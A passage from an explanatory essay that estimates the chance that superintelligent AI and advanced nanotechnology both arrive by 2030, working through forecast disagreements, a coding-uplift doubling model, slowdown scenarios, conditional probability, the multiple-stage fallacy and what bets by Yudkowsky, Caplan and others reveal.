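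Tadepalli also doubts what staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a version of this question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

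Tadepalli's argument lowers the estimate of how much AI is helping, but it doesn't show that the speedup is illusory. Progress could stay fast for a while without any feedback loop if companies keep increasing their computing power for experiments. The cause matters a lot for whether ASI arrives by 2030, because a feedback loop would grow stronger with each new model, while spending on chips is eventually limited by money and supply.

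### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Different definitions can produce very different dates, such as the medians of 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, asking people for the chance of AGI by 2040 produces a different forecast than asking them for the year when that chance reaches 50%.

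But different definitions cannot explain the gap of about 20 years between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The project's milestone is at least as hard as the panel's in most respects, because the AI has to match top experts, not just beat the 90th-percentile professional. Yet the project's forecasters think it might well arrive before 2028, and the panel's medians are around 2050.

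Part of that gap is timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's report. The project also assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The rest seems to be disagreement about whether automated AI research will set off rapid progress in every other field. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Nobody can yet use past accuracy to settle the disagreement, because no forecast of AGI itself has come due in a way that would show who is well calibrated.

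A late median also allows some chance of an early arrival. If the panel's milestone had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it had not arrived already, a median of 2047 would mean about a 14% chance by the end of 2030. The chance for ASI would be lower because it is a more demanding milestone.

Alexander's forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is more useful here because he also estimates the time from AGI to two kinds of superintelligence. The first is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives within a year of AGI, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. The second is AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives that a 25% chance within two years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within 50.

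Combining these with his dates for AGI gives about a 13% chance that the first kind will exist by the end of 2030 and about a 9% chance for the second, if we draw straight lines between his figures and assume that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. These rough estimates would be higher if the same feedback loop caused both an early AGI and a short gap, which he thinks is possible. Even so, a forecaster can give AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and still think ASI by 2030 is unlikely.

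### A shortcut to the automated coder

The clearest calculation behind the early dates comes from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. It uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so uplift minus 1 measures the extra speed that AI provides. The method assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level at which an AI counts as an automated coder:

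months = *D* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Here *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U*₁ is the uplift of an automated coder and *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for today's uplift, 20 for an automated coder's and five months for the doubling time. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

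The date depends on all three inputs, which are mostly judgement:

| Change to the inputs | Months needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.3 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
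| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 and doubling takes 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.3, doubling takes 8 months and an automated coder needs 32 | 54 | January 2031 |

The eight-month doubling time is only illustrative, but the other values have some basis. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The value of 1.3 is Tadepalli's figure for research work in general, so it may be too low for coding.

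The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the definition of an automated coder. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 39 doubles the extra speed needed, which adds one doubling, or five months. Changing the doubling time changes the length of every doubling, and the evidence for its value is thin. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first survey covered only the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the two figures are different kinds of average. After allowing for one unusually strong model, the project estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

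The project has two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on the length of tasks AI can complete. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. Their agreement is only modest support, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. Another member of the project, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

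In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test-based measures greatly overstate how capable AI is at real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from test scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of this gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. But Naam also found that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the test trend suggests. If he is right, the slower rows of the table deserve more weight.

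### From automated coder to superintelligence

If an automated coder arrived in May 2028, 31 months would remain to reach ASI by the end of 2030. The remaining steps take well under a year in *AI 2027*, but 38 months in one run of the December 2025 model with Lifland's median settings, which Taylor includes in her list. In that run, the automated coder arrives in May 2031, the superhuman AI researcher ten months later, and ASI 28 months after that. The same 38 months counted from May 2028 would put ASI in July 2031, seven months too late.

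These steps are much harder to forecast than the automated coder, because forecasters have no trend to extend. Programmers already use AI, so their speed-up can be measured, though poorly, but no AI has yet taken over a whole field of research. The first step depends on what researchers call "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Preliminary tests mentioned in the August update suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts at this, though only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

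Tadepalli points out that METR's report doesn't cover the last steps, which take AI from being superhuman at AI research to being superhuman at nearly everything. People who expect AGI late often agree that AI will automate AI research, but they think progress in other fields will be limited by the need for data from those fields, which AI researchers can't produce by writing code. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be mediocre at diplomacy or at advising surgeons if nobody had good data on what works.

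The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasting model in ways that make this stage slower. Until August, the model left out the time companies need to train a new AI before they benefit from better software. In a quarter of the model's runs, Halstead set a minimum of six months for the step from automated coder to an AI that matches the top experts, to allow for unforeseen delays. The model also leaves out things that could make progress faster, such as AI helping to design and make chips, and Lifland shortens his own estimates to allow for that.

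### What the mathematics results add

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the most surprising evidence since these forecasters began making predictions. After the Millennium Prize problem in September, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 open problems in October. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and in December Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

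These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already knew, which removes one common reason for expecting ASI to be far away. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics, AI went from the first to the second in less than a year.

They are weaker evidence about other fields. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check many proofs, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from each success. A company's strategy or a new theory of disease takes months or years to test. OpenAI's model also made progress on only roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems it tried, mostly with a single prompt. That would be an astonishing record for a mathematician, but ASI would also have to be reliable, and across virtually all cognitive tasks.

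The more surprising the results would be if ASI were not coming by 2030, the more they should change a forecast. Suppose they were twice as likely in a world heading for ASI by 2030 as in a world where AI was simply very good at mathematics. Someone who had put the chance of ASI by 2030 at 20% should then raise it to 33%, and someone who had put it at 2% should raise it to about 4%.

### What a deliberate slowdown would do to the dates

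The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows. The group did not make this clear until August 2026, and some of its members had been making different assumptions. An estimate of the chance that ASI actually arrives by 2030 also has to account for the possibility that companies or governments hold it back.

That possibility became more serious in 2026. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. After METR's report, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Amodei published his essay while METR was still gathering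 the data that showed his own company speeding up.

Even a moderate slowdown could decide whether ASI arrives before the deadline. If everybody worked at half the speed that the shortcut assumes from January 2027 onwards, the 16 or so months left until May 2028 would become 33. The automated coder would then arrive in October 2029, leaving only 14 months to reach ASI. A one-year pause would delay the automated coder to May 2029. The real delay might be shorter in either case, because companies could keep building data centres in the meantime and progress faster afterwards.

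A slowdown by American companies alone would probably gain less time. The August update put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, so if Chinese companies kept going, they would reach today's American level around the middle of 2027. They might then slow down, since they have far less computing power.

A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown by weighting the two cases by their probabilities. If ASI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed and a 10% chance under an effective slowdown, a 25% chance of such a slowdown would make the overall chance 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. With a 50% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance would be 25%.

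## Combining the estimates into one probability

The probability of both is the chance of ASI multiplied by the chance of advanced nanotechnology *given ASI*, not by the overall chance of nanotechnology. Suppose a forecaster gives ASI a 40% chance by 2030 and APM a 7% chance, and thinks only an ASI could develop APM that soon. Every future with APM by 2030 then also contains ASI, so the chance of both is 7%. Multiplying 40% by 7% gives 2.8%, which is too low because the 7% already accounts for the chance that ASI doesn't arrive.

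People also make the opposite mistake and rate a pair of events as likelier than one of them alone. The pair can't be likelier, because each event happens whenever both do. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters make it too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations that year, and gave an average of 0.47%.

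The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a cause. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and that the answer raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's age with an unrelated man's heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

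The prediction "An ASI arrives in 2028 and invents the nanofactory" has the same form as the Poland story. It can sound more likely than the claim that nanofactories will exist by 2030, even though it is only one way that claim could come true.

### Snodin's sum for 2040

The nearest thing to a published calculation is in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. It estimates the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, starting with transformative AI, a lower bar than ASI:

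- a 16% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible in principle
- a 40% chance that it then arrives between transformative AI and 2040

Multiplying these gives about 3%. Snodin adds a 1% to 2% chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first, for a total of 4% to 5%. He calls the numbers "very made up" and invites readers to substitute their own. Many people would now use a higher number than 16%, since forecasting sites give AGI about a 50% chance by 2030. Changing the 16% to 60% would increase the 3% to 12%. Earlier AI would also leave more time to develop nanotechnology, which should raise the 40%.

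Readers of the post disagreed most about the chance of advanced nanotechnology without transformative AI. One put it below 1 in 10,000, arguing that no existing research programme leads there by 2040 and that simulations are too slow and inaccurate to replace much of the work. Another, who had once been involved in a relevant startup, thought an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could probably build Drexler's version in under ten years for about a billion dollars, though it was unclear who would pay. Snodin replied to the first reader that 99.99% confidence is hard to justify, because the most extreme outcomes tend to involve assumptions that forecasters didn't know they were making.

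That dispute hardly affects the prediction for 2030. A future with nanotechnology and no ASI doesn't count, so we can drop nearly all of the extra 1% to 2%. A little could remain, because nanotechnology might arrive first and provide the computers for an ASI. But if we spread Snodin's 1% to 2% evenly over the 18 years to 2040, any four of those years account for only 0.2% to 0.4%, and ASI would still have to follow before the deadline.

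### The same sum for 2030

The calculation for 2030 needs the same three ingredients. The inputs below are illustrative:

- ASI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the years 2027 to 2030, or 40% in all, and arrives in the middle of the year.
- APM has a 50% chance of being feasible, roughly the middle of Snodin's range.
- If APM is feasible, the lag after ASI has the same chance of ending in each year that it lasts.

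With a constant yearly chance, the lag is described by a single number, its median *m*. The chance that it ends within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If the median is three years, the yearly chance is about 21%. An ASI that arrives in mid-2027 has 3.5 years before the deadline, so the chance of APM in time, if it is feasible, is 1 − 2^(−3.5/3), or 55%. That year therefore contributes 10% × 50% × 55%, or 2.8%, to the total. The other years contribute less because they leave less time:

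| ASI arrives in the middle of | Years left | Chance the lag ends in time | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5 | 55% | 2.8% |
| 2028 | 2.5 | 44% | 2.2% |
| 2029 | 1.5 | 29% | 1.5% |
| 2030 | 0.5 | 11% | 0.5% |

The total probability is about 7%. A median lag of one year gives about 13%, and a median of ten years gives about 2.5%. Ajeya Cotra's estimate of one to two years is near the short end of this one-to-ten-year range, and Snodin's 40% implies a median of about 7 to 11 years.

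The chance of ASI makes at least as much difference. The next table varies only that chance, using figures from across the range of current views. Two of the figures stand in for direct forecasts of ASI by 2030. The 1% is the base-rate estimate for AGI, which is easier to achieve than ASI. The 65% is the top of the AI Futures Project's November range for AI that matches the top experts before 2028, so it works as a forecast of ASI by 2030 only if ASI follows within three years.

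| Chance of ASI by 2030 | Where it comes from | Median lag of 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Base rates | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 13% | Scott Alexander's estimates | 4% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 40% | Illustration | 13% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 65% | AI Futures Project, top of range | 22% | 11% | 4% |

The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest, mostly because of disagreement about ASI. Feasibility has a smaller but still considerable effect. With a 40% chance of ASI and a three-year lag, Snodin's feasibility range of 20% to 70% gives a combined probability of 3% to 10%.

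The feasibility of APM also limits the combined probability. If ASI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and APM has a 50% chance of being possible at all, the combined probability cannot exceed 20%, even if ASI would build a nanofactory immediately. For both to be more likely than not, every estimate must be high, such as a 90% chance of ASI, an 80% chance that APM is possible and a 70% chance that ASI develops it by 2030, which multiply to just over 50%.

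### What the simple model leaves out

The chance of both arriving by 2030 depends on when ASI arrives as well as how likely it is. With a three-year median lag, that chance would be 11% if the whole 40% for ASI fell in mid-2027, and 2% if it all fell in mid-2030. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of ASI by 2030 could therefore differ fivefold on the chance of both.

Assuming a constant yearly chance also allows the lag to end almost at once, which overstates the probability if somebody has to build instruments and run experiments first. If the lag after ASI had to last at least a year, and its median was still three years, the total would fall from 7% to just under 6%. Work done by less advanced AI before ASI arrived could raise the total.

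Most people are unsure how long the lag would be, so they should calculate the probability for each plausible median lag and then average the results. If medians of one, three and ten years are equally plausible, this gives 7.6%. Averaging the medians first, to get 4.7 years, and then calculating the probability gives only 4.9%, because it loses most of the contribution from the one-year median, which accounts for more than half of the chance of meeting the deadline.

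The model also uses the same lag whenever ASI arrives. If an early ASI had more laboratory work left to do, the lag would be longest when ASI arrived with the most time left before the deadline, and 7% would be too high. But if ASI arrived early because intelligence was more powerful than expected at solving all kinds of problems, the lag would probably be short too, and 7% would be too low.

### Does multiplying make everything look unlikely?

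Calculations like this one have a critic in Yudkowsky, who thinks they are an easy way to reach a falsely low answer. A good test case is a paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they multiplied ten steps:

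| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
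| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Much of the pessimism in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate comes from what they chose to forecast. They say that a superhuman but expensive AGI would not qualify, but a single ASI would be enough for the 2030 prediction, even if it were very costly. Dropping their steps on cost, robots and mass production raises their answer from 0.4% to about 9%. The higher figure still isn't an estimate for ASI, but the size of the change shows that 0.4% is a poor guide to the chance of ASI.

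Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "multiple stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes his three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*: people update too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make anything look almost impossible. Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Six stages at even odds multiply to 1 in 64, but Trump won. Each stage he survived was evidence that Silver's picture of the race was wrong, so it should have raised the estimated chance that he would survive the next.

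Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman agrees that the method can mislead but thinks it is usually a good one. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and it does better than guessing the final figure directly. He points out that two examples are too few to show that the method generally fails.

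Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They accept that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low answer, but they say they avoided the two usual errors because their steps are general enough to cover many routes and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they assume that a world close to cheap AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does and would face a higher risk of war.

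They add that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. They argue that an initial estimate of the chance that a weighted 20-sided die lands on 20 should be near 5%, not 50%, and they think many more possible futures lack transformative AGI than include it. They list 20 ways to miss the target and two ways to hit it, which suggests a starting point of 9%. This defence is weak, as they nearly admit, because listing 20 ways to succeed and two to fail would give a starting point of 91%.

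The best criticism concerned the last five steps, which are all things that could slow AI down. A critic added three that could speed it up: an international race, breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and a surge of investment. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raised the combined probability from 0.4% to more than 14%. Sanders replied that including such events was very reasonable. An estimate that counts possible delays but not events that could offset them will nearly always be too low.

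The calculation for 2030 is less exposed to these problems because it has only three factors. ASI wouldn't change the laws of physics, so its arrival should hardly affect the chance that APM is feasible. The lag covers every route from ASI to APM, including routes nobody has thought of. But a sceptic could reintroduce the fallacy by splitting the lag into design, instruments, a first assembler and a working factory. If each of those four stages were given even odds, the chance of finishing in time would fall to 6%, compared with an average of 35% in the three-year case. But an ASI that had completed the first three within two years would have much better than even odds on the fourth.

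### What bets reveal

Probabilities like these are easy to manipulate, so we might prefer to look at what people will bet money on. The best-known bet on a disaster from AI is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030, a year before the deadline used here. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended.

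The probability implied by the bet's terms depends on the interest rate we choose. At 3% a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $147 in 13 years. Yudkowsky expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the world ends, so he gains on average if *p* is above about 27%. At 1% interest the threshold is 43%, and at 5.5% it is zero, because the $100 would grow enough to cover the full $200 repayment. Caplan regards the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and other readers pointed out that Yudkowsky might default or that both men might forget the bet.

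The bet with Caplan does not show that Yudkowsky believed in a 27% chance of doom by 2030. He had lost two bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival. He wrote under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. The bet is also weak evidence about ASI, since Caplan wins if a superintelligence arrives and leaves people alive.

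The economist James Miller proposed a bet closer to nanotechnology. He offered Ray Kurzweil a small sum in return for a solid diamond sphere ten metres across, to be delivered at an agreed future date. Kurzweil would profit easily if nanotechnology made diamond almost free. He declined on the reasonable ground that such a diamond might still be hard to make even if all his predictions came true.

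Arnold Kling, who discussed the offer on Econlib (2005), gave a 70% chance that the sphere would cost only $100 in 2030 and a 30% chance that it would cost $10 million. On those figures the expected cost is about $3 million, which at 3% interest was worth $1.4 million in 2005. Someone who thought cheap diamonds were likely would still have wanted more than a million dollars to take the bet, because the price mostly reflects how much they would lose if they were wrong.

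The sphere was also a poor test of the technology. It would weigh about 1,800 tonnes, and one of Kling's readers calculated that the carbon alone would cost more than $33,000, even from cheap coal. At $1,000 per kilogram, the maximum cost under the definition of consequential APM, the diamond would cost $1.8 billion, so the bet could have bankrupted Kurzweil even if he was right about nanotechnology. Another reader suggested a more practical bet that would exchange the 2005 price of ten carats of diamonds for 200 carats in 2030. But cheaper laboratory-grown diamonds could decide that bet without APM.

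A deeper problem with bets of this kind is that money may be worth much less to the winner in a transformed world. Kling expected that if the diamond became cheap, his family would be so rich that his winnings would hardly matter. Suppose somebody gives the double prediction a 20% chance but thinks a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to them if it came true. They should pay at most 2.4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if both technologies arrive, and an observer who read that price as a probability would underestimate their belief about eightfold. Miller replied that Kling should then be eager to take money now and repay it when he was rich. That is true, but it makes the price harder to interpret, because an eager borrower and a confident sceptic could accept the same deal.

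Such a bet might be impossible to settle anyway. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox points out that the bettors could be dead or changed beyond recognition, and the currency could be gone. His own bet with the economist Robin Hanson, about whether the first dominant AGI will be a copy of human brains, uses shares instead of cash and is void if its terms no longer make sense. Fox suggests betting instead on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. For example, two people who disagree about 2030 could bet now on what a panel of forecasters will say at the end of 2028, when the winner could still spend the money.
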